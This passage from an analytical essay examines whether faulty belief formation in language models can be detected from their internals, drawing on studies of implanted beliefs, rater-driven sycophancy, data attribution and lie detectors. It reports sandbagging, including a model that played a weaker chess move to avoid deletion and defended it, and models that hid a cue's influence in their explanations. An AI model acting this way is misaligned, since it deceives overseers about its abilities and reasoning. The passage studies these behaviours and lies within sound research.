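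When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave correct solutions 59 per cent of the probability, compared with the 50 per cent it would have given by copying their frequency in the training data. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, correct solutions received only about half the probability, even in models with 3 billion weights. The exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first step of each solution, where correct solutions received more than half. When texts using a consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, models gave the false solution a higher probability in 72 per cent of comparisons. At four to one, they did so in 90 per cent.

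Krestnikov concludes that training has no inherent "truth compass", at least in these settings. But a reader who knew only those texts would also have no good reason to prefer one consistent system to the other, so the experiment does little to show whether training handles evidence badly.

Experiments that give a model some reason to prefer one source are more informative. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on definitions such as "xyz means Cleopatra". Each definition was tagged with one of two random strings. The first tag appeared only on definitions that matched the other training data, and the second only on definitions that didn't. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, where only the tags indicated which were right. The model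 made more use of the new definitions that had the first tag.

The difference was small, and in the family of models tested it became noticeable only at about a billion weights. It also depended on word order. In one test it disappeared when the famous name came before the made-up one, although the definition contains the same information either way. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar result with two fictitious news outlets, in which models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers.

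Models also have preferences before such training begins. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of invented people. The model favoured newspaper style over novel style 64 per cent of the time, and correct spelling over poor spelling about 60 per cent of the time. To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers invented newspapers and varied how often each agreed with the other documents. The model came to favour the newspapers that agreed with the majority.

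That is a sensible way to judge a source, but if most documents share an error, the sources that repeat it will look reliable. Repetition can also affect which source a model favors when the conflicting texts are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source could reverse this preference.

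These findings are compatible with the weak effect of credibility on implanted beliefs. Li and colleagues represented two conflicting sources equally, so a modest preference for one could decide the outcome. Slocum's fabricated documents all agreed, and with 40,000 of them, even a reader who gave each one little weight would end up convinced.

### A common human error and a rewarded answer

Suppose a model believes the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. The model learned this from people who repeated it in good faith, and nobody set out to implant the belief. Liu, Lv and colleagues, in *PretrainRL*, attribute such errors to unbalanced training data, which can lead a model to assign a higher probability to a falsehood than to the truth.

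The belief is false, but whether the process that formed it was also faulty depends on what else the model read. Encyclopedias and neurologists reject this myth, so the training text probably contained a good correction. A careful reader would give that correction more weight than a thousand pages that had copied the myth from one another. For other errors, the training text may contain no correction. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) points out that a true account may be missing from the data because it was passed on orally, written in a less widely used language, or censored. A model that believes the prevailing false account in such a case may have weighed its evidence correctly.

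A belief strengthened by raters is different because what strengthened it may not be evidence. After the main training, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

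A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 60 per cent of the time. In the standard model of such comparisons, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. If training optimally balances reward against staying close to the original model, it multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away. When β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that people who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and checking whether raters agree with each other would not remove it.

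Suppose this kind of training has made a model more confident that a supplement prevents colds, because raters liked reassuring answers. Their approval isn't evidence that the supplement works, so the belief was formed by a faulty process even if it is true. If the supplement doesn't work, the belief is also false. But if the raters had looked up the clinical trials before choosing, their choices would have given the model evidence, and a true belief strengthened by those choices would not be distorted in either sense.

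An investigator would also have to establish that the reward changed the belief and not just what the model writes.

### The argument from training history

All these judgments depend on facts about training, such as whether the raters checked their answers, so it is hard to judge a stored belief from the model's internals alone.

In the miniature version of gradient descent, an assertion followed by a denial moved the weight from 0.5 to 0.375. A denial followed by a noncommittal document, which has a value of 0.5, moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.375. The two models are now identical, although they learned from different documents. Two full-sized training runs could in principle also end in the same weights, even if one used honest reports and the other used forgeries. A definition of distortion that refers to a belief's origin could classify the belief differently in the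 two models. Under such a definition, by the same-internals test, a snapshot of the weights is not enough to determine whether the belief is distorted.

Two training runs that differ in a single example will practically never end with the same weights. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* proves that in a miniature version of training, two such runs never reach the same weight after that example, however long they continue on the same data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that in real training, tiny variations in the hardware make even two repetitions of the same run drift apart.

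A model's weights also retain some traces of its history. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) detected from the weights that one model descended from another, even after a further 750 billion tokens of training. However, the test treats two models that started from different random weights as independent, even if they were trained on the same documents. Traces like these might help an investigator guess how a belief arose, but they do not show whether a report was honest. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* instead checks how a developer trained a model by using a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved during training.

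### Tracing a belief to its documents

An investigator who has the training data can try to find the documents behind a belief. The most direct method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the belief changes, but this is far too expensive to do for every document. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

influence of document *z* on answer *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

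L is the prediction error, and the gradients ∇L(*z*) and ∇L(*q*) describe how changing each weight would affect the error on the document and on the answer. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the error in different directions. The score is high when learning the document would have made the answer more likely.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such methods by teaching a small Qwen model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent of them. Another method, EK-FAC, dropped from 70 to 45 per cent. The researchers then changed how the methods treat confident predictions and scored only the most relevant tokens in each document, which raised the share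 found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

The weakness matters for implanted beliefs and common errors because models usually learn them from many documents. Removing any one of Slocum's 40,000 documents would probably have had almost no effect on the belief.

Some beliefs may not come from a distinct set of documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that were well supported in the training text, removing those sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 20 per cent. The models could apparently still get many answers from looser associations or from related facts. Even a complete list of a belief's sources would not show whether it was reasonable to trust them.

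### How a model keeps a belief

The process-based definition also covers how a model maintains a belief, meaning how it responds to new evidence against that belief. The argument from history does not apply here, because two models with identical weights would respond identically to the same evidence, whatever their histories. An investigator can present such evidence today and observe the response.

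We often have to judge people's beliefs this way too. Someone may remember that a drug is dangerous but forget whether they learned it from a doctor or a tabloid. We can still ask whether they would change their mind after reading a good clinical trial that found the drug safe.

Slocum's implanted beliefs seem at first to do badly on this test. When challenged by another model, the models often argued back, citing details of the invented world. One reasoning model acknowledged that the common advice is to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on the implanted 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training does not encourage reasoning models to criticise their deeply held beliefs.

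However, a model can be right to keep a belief when challenged. If a model has a credence of 0.99 in a claim and a source that is right 90 per cent of the time denies it, the odds should fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1, which leaves a credence of 0.92. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. Slocum and colleagues mostly recorded which answer the model gave, so their results cannot distinguish a model that lowered its confidence by the right amount from one that did not lower it at all.

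A better test would measure the change in credence and compare an implanted belief with an ordinary one that the model holds equally firmly. The two might behave alike. Smith and colleagues suspect that how much a belief shifts with context depends mostly on its subject, not its origin. If so, a definition based on how a belief is maintained would treat a belief learned from forgeries the same as one learned from honest reports.

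Judging a belief by how the model revises it can therefore miss a fault in how the belief was formed. The model that raters made too confident about the supplement might lower its confidence by the right amount when shown a good trial, but until then it would keep recommending the supplement to everyone who asked.

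## Whether a faulty process can be read from a model's internals

Training made the model too confident about the supplement, but its weights don't contain a full record of how that happened. A belief a model forms during a run is easier to study, because an investigator can save every activation between the question and the answer.

### The case for an internal check

The cause of a model's answer is a fact about the run that produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, got a cosine of 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, regardless of the cosine's true value. An investigator could discover this without knowing the true value.

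The general argument resembles the one about falsehood, but it reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. A model's weights and activations determine which of its states caused which others during a run. The weights also determine how the model would have responded to a different input.
2. Two models with identical internals therefore cannot differ in whether the answer came before the reasoning, or in whether it depended on a hint.
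3. By the same-internals test, internals are enough to settle both questions, and nobody needs to know the correct answer.

Models often choose each word partly at random, so a hint changes only the probability of an answer. The weights fix those probabilities too, so the argument still holds.

However, the argument covers only how a model formed a belief. Under the process-based definition, a belief is distorted only if the model formed it badly, and judging that requires a standard of good reasoning.

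An internal check may still be possible when the investigator has to supply the standard for judging the model. Bayes' rule, for example, is the same everywhere, so two identical models would either both follow it or both break it. The check becomes difficult when the standard depends on a fact that could differ between identical models, such as whether a test is broken.

### What each level of access can settle

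The table applies this to three possible faults. In principle, a complete snapshot is enough for every finding in the middle three columns, but in practice investigators need the text and the reruns. The last column shows what they must add before they can call the finding a fault.

| Possible fault | Snapshot of one run | Input added | Reruns added | Needed to call it a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
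| **The conclusion came first** | A probe may find an early answer | The request shows what the steps were for | Changing the early answer shows whether the steps change to suit it | A rule that supporting steps must be able to count against the answer |
| **The answer depended on an irrelevant cue** | A probe may find that the model represents the cue | The text shows what the cue was | Removing the cue shows whether the answer changes | Whether the cue has any bearing on the truth |
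| **The evidence got too little weight** | A probe may estimate the final credence | The text shows what the evidence was | Varying the evidence shows how far it moves the odds | How reliable the source is |

A model's internals come closest to settling whether a process was faulty when the suspected fault is reasoning from the conclusion. The standard is a rule about reasoning, so the only fact needed from outside the run is what the user asked for, and a complete snapshot normally contains that. The request matters because dividing 4 by 5 would have been the right method if the user had asked what number gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

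Even a rationalised answer may rest on good evidence, so the investigator still has to ask what the answer depended on.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) showed models some questions in which a star marked the correct answer, then put a star beside a wrong answer to a new question. One question asked how best to record the size, number and weight of fish from several places. The model chose a chart when there was no star, but when a star was beside "a graph", it chose the graph and said that a graph suited such measurements, without mentioning the star.

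Rerunning the question without the star shows that the model's answer depended on it. But the star had marked the correct answer in every earlier example, so the model had some reason to trust it. Whether the star was irrelevant depends on the definition. Suppose two identical models take the same test, but one examiner stars correct answers and the other stars wrong ones. If a cue is irrelevant when it has no real connection with the truth, the star's relevance depends on the examiner and cannot be determined from the models' internals. If a cue is irrelevant when the model has no reason to think it is connected with the truth, the star is irrelevant for both models or for neither. By this second definition, the model's explanation was unfaithful, but its answer may have been reasonable.

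Some cues are almost always irrelevant. For example, a user's hope that a patch is safe does not make the patch safer. An investigator who treats that hope as irrelevant is still relying on a fact about the world, but one that hardly needs checking.

Giving evidence the wrong weight is the hardest of these faults to judge. Reruns can show that the careless patch model halves its odds after a failed test, but not whether that is the right amount. That depends on the test's reliability, which an investigator could take from three sources.

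Whether a model's process is faulty can depend on the test it relies on. Suppose two identical models read the same description of a test. The description is accurate for the first model's test, but the second model's test is broken and gives random results. Both models divide their odds by four after a failure. Judged by how the tests really work, the second model gave far too much weight to a meaningless result, and examining its internals could not reveal this.

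Another is the description that the models read. Both models weighed the result correctly given that description, and an investigator who had the input could confirm that they did.

The investigator could also use the model's belief about the test. Suppose a probe shows that the careless model believes the test is sound, but reruns show that it only halves its odds after a failure. The model is then giving the failure less weight than its own belief about the test warrants. The investigator can detect this mismatch without knowing anything about the test. It is the best candidate for a purely internal sign of evidence discounting, though it depends on the probe reading the belief correctly.

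### The deceived twin

Choosing between these standards means taking a side in an old dispute about justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* defines internalism as the view that justification is determined entirely by what is internal to the thinker. Externalists deny this. Reliabilists are externalists, because how often a process produces true beliefs depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

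The main support for internalism comes from the case of the demon's victims, known as the new evil demon problem. In *Internalism Re-explained*, Wedgwood compares two possible worlds in which you have the same experiences, apparent memories and intuitions, and form, keep and revise the same beliefs through the same reasoning. In one, a demon makes many of your experiences misleading, so many of your beliefs are false, while in the other almost all your experiences are accurate. Wedgwood thinks it is clear that the same beliefs are rational in both worlds.

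If that is right, the model with the broken test was as rational as its twin. An investigator could then judge the reasoning without checking the test.

But the example is less helpful for beliefs a model learned in training, because two models can have identical weights after different training, whereas Wedgwood's twins went through the same reasoning from the start. Someone could accept everything Wedgwood says about the demon and still think a belief's history matters.

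What counts as internal also matters. Srinivasan, in *Radical Externalism*, takes internalism to be the view that justification depends on facts the believer can reach by introspection. A model's activations are physically inside it, but the model may be unable to report on most of them. On this view, a trace showing that a star determined the answer might have no bearing on whether the belief was justified. An internals-only definition of distortion therefore has to count everything in the weights and activations as internal.

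Srinivasan also challenges internalism with cases of "bad ideology", in which widespread false beliefs and social oppression support each other. Suppose everyone a girl knows says that girls cannot do mathematics, and her teachers treat each of her mistakes as further proof. She concludes that she has no talent for it. She may have reasoned well from what she was told, but something seems wrong with her belief besides its being false. Srinivasan argues that externalism looks more attractive in such cases, although they have the same structure as the cases that usually count against it.

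Reliabilists can say the problem is that trusting these teachers is a poor way to learn about her abilities. An internalist can reply that the fault lies with the teachers. The review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews supports internalism more generally. It uses the demon's victims to argue that a justified belief need not be reliably formed, and Truenorth's sense of direction to argue that reliability is not enough for justification.

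These examples show that an internal check can assess how well a model handled the information it was given, but will miss beliefs the model formed by reasoning carefully from a corrupt source. They do not settle whether such beliefs should count as distorted.

### Kelly's externalism about bias

In *Political Epistemology, Rationality, and Externalism about Bias* (2025), Kelly argues that two people could be alike in all their internal states, and in how those states cause one another, and still differ in their biases. The case for checking a model's internals for bias relies on tracing which states caused which others. If Kelly's view also holds for models, even a perfect trace would not be enough to determine whether a model is biased.

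In *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, a talk on the same ideas, Kelly says that people can be biased because of their social environment even if all their internal cognitive processes work perfectly.

For example, suppose the patch model's test reports come from a programmer who wants the patches approved. The programmer reruns any failed test, up to three runs in total, and reports a pass if any run passes. If the runs are independent, the programmer will report a pass for about 99 per cent of safe patches and 49 per cent of unsafe ones. The model has no information about the extra runs and follows Bayes' rule.

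| Report | Reports per 100 patches | Model's credence that the patch is safe | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Failed | 11 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Both errors favour "safe". The model's average credence that a patch is safe is 0.89, although only 80 of the 100 patches are safe. An identical model with an honest programmer would be perfectly calibrated. If a systematic lean towards one answer is enough to make a model biased, only one of these identical models is biased.

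Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm, which leads naturally to this verdict if accuracy is a norm for beliefs. Internalists deny that it is, as they did in the case of the people who thought the sun circled the earth. They would say that the model followed the norm of fitting its beliefs to its evidence, and that the programmer is the biased one.

Another argument for externalism does not depend on accuracy being a norm. Kelly holds that bias typically involves treating like cases differently, and the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the cases must be alike in relevant respects. Whether they are may depend on facts outside the model. For example, giving failed tests half the weight of passed ones is a bias if both results are equally trustworthy, but good judgement if the test is flaky enough. An internalist would have to say that it depends instead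 on whether the model has reason to think the results are equally trustworthy.

In the same talk, Kelly argues that rationality can require a person to be biased, in a sense of "biased" that is a criticism, and that the person could then avoid the bias only by being irrational. The patch model seems to be in this position. It has no reason to suspect the programmer, so it could avoid leaning towards "safe" only by departing from Bayes' rule.

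Kelly and Wedgwood can therefore both be right, since the deceived twin may be exactly as rational as the other and still be biased. Choosing between them depends on whether "distorted" should mean irrational or biased in Kelly's sense. The first meaning is more useful to someone who wants to repair a model, because changing how the deceived twin reasons would be the wrong repair. The second matters more to someone deciding whether to install patches on that model's advice.

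In *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022), the philosopher Louise Antony argues that bad human biases are bad because they operate in the wrong contexts, and that "the problem lies with the environment, not the biases". On this view, an investigator might find a bias inside a model, such as an assumption that test reports are honest, but would have to look at where the model is used to know whether the bias is harmful.

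### Introspection and asking the model

Kelly also says that people cannot reliably find their own biases by looking inward. Psychologists have plenty of evidence for this, but in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2023), Kelly makes the stronger claim that it is necessarily true, so that even God could not have made creatures who reliably detect their own biases by introspection. This is striking because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, philosophers often consider introspective knowledge especially secure.

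As Kishore (2024) explains in a review of Kelly's book, introspection misses real biases more often than it finds nonexistent ones.

Externalism would explain why introspection has to be unreliable. If a bias depends partly on a person's surroundings, they cannot find it just by looking inward. Introspection may also be unreliable because biased people use their biased views to check themselves. The jealous husband, reviewing his reasons, would still see a new dress every day as evidence of an affair.

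In the *Philosophical Studies* exchange, Daniel Greco questioned Kelly's claims about introspection. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* that his claims, once clarified, are consistent with the possibilities Greco raises. He also accepts that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research. An unreliable method can still succeed sometimes, so Kelly can accept that people sometimes notice a bias by introspection.

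An investigator who reads a model's activations is examining another system, which avoids one of the two problems with introspection. Someone with no stake in whether the patches are safe can apply Bayes' rule to the careless model without sharing its lean towards "safe". But if bias depends on the model's surroundings, an investigator who looks only at the internals can't detect it any better than the model can. For example, the investigator couldn't find out what the programmer did with the failed tests by probing the activations.

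Asking a model about its own reasoning is closer to introspection, and there is some evidence that it works less well than asking about someone else's. Hopkins and colleagues gave models transcripts of conversations and asked either "Did you lie?" or whether the AI in the conversation had lied. Models of every size did better on the question about another AI. The researchers suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when the question is about itself.

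People show a similar gap. *Motivated bias blind spot* (Cruz and Mata, 2025) reports that psychologists attribute it to people judging themselves by introspection and others by behaviour. The paper also found that how much bias people admit to depends on how desirable the bias is. The gap may have a different cause in models, but in both cases denying a bias is weak evidence of not having it.

A false self-report can still be reasonable. Silins argues in *The Evil Demon Inside* that people could be as radically deceived about their own minds as the demon's victims are about the outside world, and uses such cases to defend a form of internalism about introspection. The model that chose the graph may be a small-scale example. If it believed it had chosen the graph because graphs suit measurements, that belief was false, but it might have been reasonable given the information available to whatever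 part of the model wrote the explanation.

### How process probes get their labels

A probe might avoid these problems by detecting the process directly. Researchers would need examples of sound and faulty processes to train it on, but they cannot label those examples by reading activations they do not yet understand.

Mirtaheri and Belkin got their labels by comparing answers with and without a hint. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, which is an advantage over truth probes. Once trained, the probe needs only the activations from a single run.

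The probe still relies on work that researchers did outside that run. They chose the hints, made the comparisons, and decided that a change of answer should count as "motivated". In a hospital where models consult reliable specialists, a probe trained on these labels might flag a model for sensibly accepting a specialist's advice, because the labels did not separate sound deference from rationalisation.

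The comparisons can also mislead. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled a response as sycophantic if the answer moved towards the user's view. But adding a hint sometimes changes an answer at random, in either direction, and they realised that their method had counted random changes towards the user as sycophancy. For their main experiments, they had GPT-5 judge each case with full information about how they had produced it. This changed about a quarter of the labels overall and 46 per cent of the labels for one kind of sycophancy, in which a model favours text presented as its own.

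Mirtaheri and Belkin's labels are probably less affected. They had the models choose the most probable token every time, which removes sampling randomness, although slightly different wording can still change a close decision. They also report that models seldom switched to an option the hint did not name. On a four-option question, a random switch would land on such an option two times out of three, so these switches should have been common if many of the motivated answers were random changes.

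### Whether detectors work on new distortions

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested their probes on questions that did not appear in the training data in any hinted version, which guards against a probe that has memorised particular questions. An auditor would have a harder task, because the influence on a model might be nothing like an expert's hint. It could be a reward, a customer's wishes or something nobody has thought of.

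Auditors who suspect a particular cue may not need a probe, because they can remove the cue and run the model again. A probe would still save time and could pick out cases to rerun. It would be most valuable for influences that nobody suspects, since auditors wouldn't know what to remove. But it can detect those influences only if what it learned from known cues also applies to unknown ones.

The lie-detector study gives some reason for doubt. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In some settings, models contradicted facts they had stated correctly when asked neutrally. In others, they agreed with a user's mistake, justified an answer marked with a star without mentioning the star, or deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In one case of sandbagging, a model was warned that it would be deleted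 if its chess rating rose too high, and it chose a weaker move and then defended it.

The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer with one letter whether it contained a lie. They trained on half of the kinds of lie and tested on both halves. They measured success by AUROC, which is the same as the AUC used for the hint probes.

| Kinds of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|
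| Included in training, before training | 0.60 |
| Included in training, after training | 0.95 |
| Not included in training | 0.70 to 0.75 |

The trained detectors were barely better at detecting new kinds of lie than the same models given a suitable prompt and no training. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap.

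The exceptions suggest that the detectors had learned what each setting looked like rather than what the lies had in common. A detector trained on models that denied being able to do an ASCII task also worked well on sandbagging in chess, where models again pretended to be less able than they were. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. But detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role play, and those trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging. How similar two settings looked was a better predictor of transfer than the researchers' categories of lie.

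These results are a reason to be cautious about process probes, but the study did not test them. Its detectors were language models trained to answer a question about a transcript, whereas a probe reads activations. The study was also about lies, and a model can have a distorted belief without lying. Hopkins and colleagues say that methods based on internal representations might do better, though these have their own difficulties with new cases.

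One explanation Hopkins and colleagues suggest for the failure is that a model may have no access to its own decision process. In the example with the fish, one process may have picked the graph because of the star, while another wrote the explanation from the content of the question. If no information passed between them, training the model to answer "Did you lie?" would mean training it to report something it could not detect. A probe might still find the star's influence in the activations, because it does not depend on what the model can report. Hopkins and colleagues did not examine the models' internals to test this explanation.

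The other explanations are less encouraging, because they suggest that the labels may be wrong. Some of the supposed lies may have been automatic reactions to a cue, and in others the prompt may have changed what the model believed. A detector trained on such examples could score well by detecting a change of context. Similarly, a process probe trained on expert hints could score well by detecting that the prompt mentions an expert and that the model is unsure of its answer. It would still work on new questions with the same hint, but might fail if the model were influenced by a reward instead.

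There may also be no single internal feature for a probe to find. Johnson argues in *The (Dis)unity of Psychological (Social) Bias* (2024) that biases share the function of settling what the evidence leaves open, but that social biases differ systematically in the mental states and processes that carry it out. Kelly's book also treats people's biases as dispositions that many mechanisms could produce. If models are similar, the activations behind excessive trust in an expert might have little in common with those behind a refusal to accept bad news, even though both count as faulty reasoning.

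Researchers could test whether a faulty process can be read from a model's internals by training a probe on one kind of influence, such as an expert's hint, and testing it on others, such as a reward for a particular answer or a false note that the model had already checked its work. They should include cases in which the influence was a good reason to change the answer. A probe that flagged those cases as often as the faulty ones would be detecting influence in general rather than faulty reasoning.

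### A definition that uses only internals

A process-based definition that relied only on internals would have to judge a model by its own evidence and its own view of that evidence. It might say that a belief is distorted if the model broke a stated rule of reasoning in forming or keeping it, given what it had read and how reliable it took each source to be. Whoever proposed the definition would have to specify four things:

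1. The rule, such as Bayes' rule, and how large a departure from it counts.
2. What the model's evidence is. It would have to be the text that the model received, whether or not the text was true.
3. How to read the model's beliefs about its sources, since these replace the facts about how reliable the sources are.
4. Which part of the computation counts as the process, which is the generality problem again.

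Under this definition, the careless patch model's belief after a failed test is distorted if the model believes the test is sound. The graph belief is not distorted if the model had learned to trust the star, even though the model's explanation was unfaithful. Neither verdict depends on what the world outside the model is like, so the definition passes the same-internals test.

It would not cover beliefs that are false only because the evidence was misleading, and under a process-based definition it shouldn't. But it would also miss the lean towards "safe" that the programmer caused by rerunning failed tests, and the girl's belief that she has no talent for mathematics. It would miss many faults from training as well, because a model that raters had made too confident about a supplement could reason perfectly from that confidence in every later run.

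The most serious gap comes from judging the model's updates by its own view of its sources. Suppose the careless model also believes that tests often fail because of a slow network, and holds this belief only because training rewarded answers that approved patches. Given that belief, halving the odds after a failure could be what Bayes' rule requires. The model's beliefs about the patches would then no longer count as distorted, even though it treats every patch as it did before.

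An investigator could check for this by showing the model records of failed tests that were rerun on a fast network and failed again. If the model kept blaming the network no matter how many records it saw, it would be discounting evidence about the tests, and the definition would apply. But if it stopped blaming the network once the records warranted it, it would count as having reasoned well throughout, even though it had played down failed tests until someone showed it the records.
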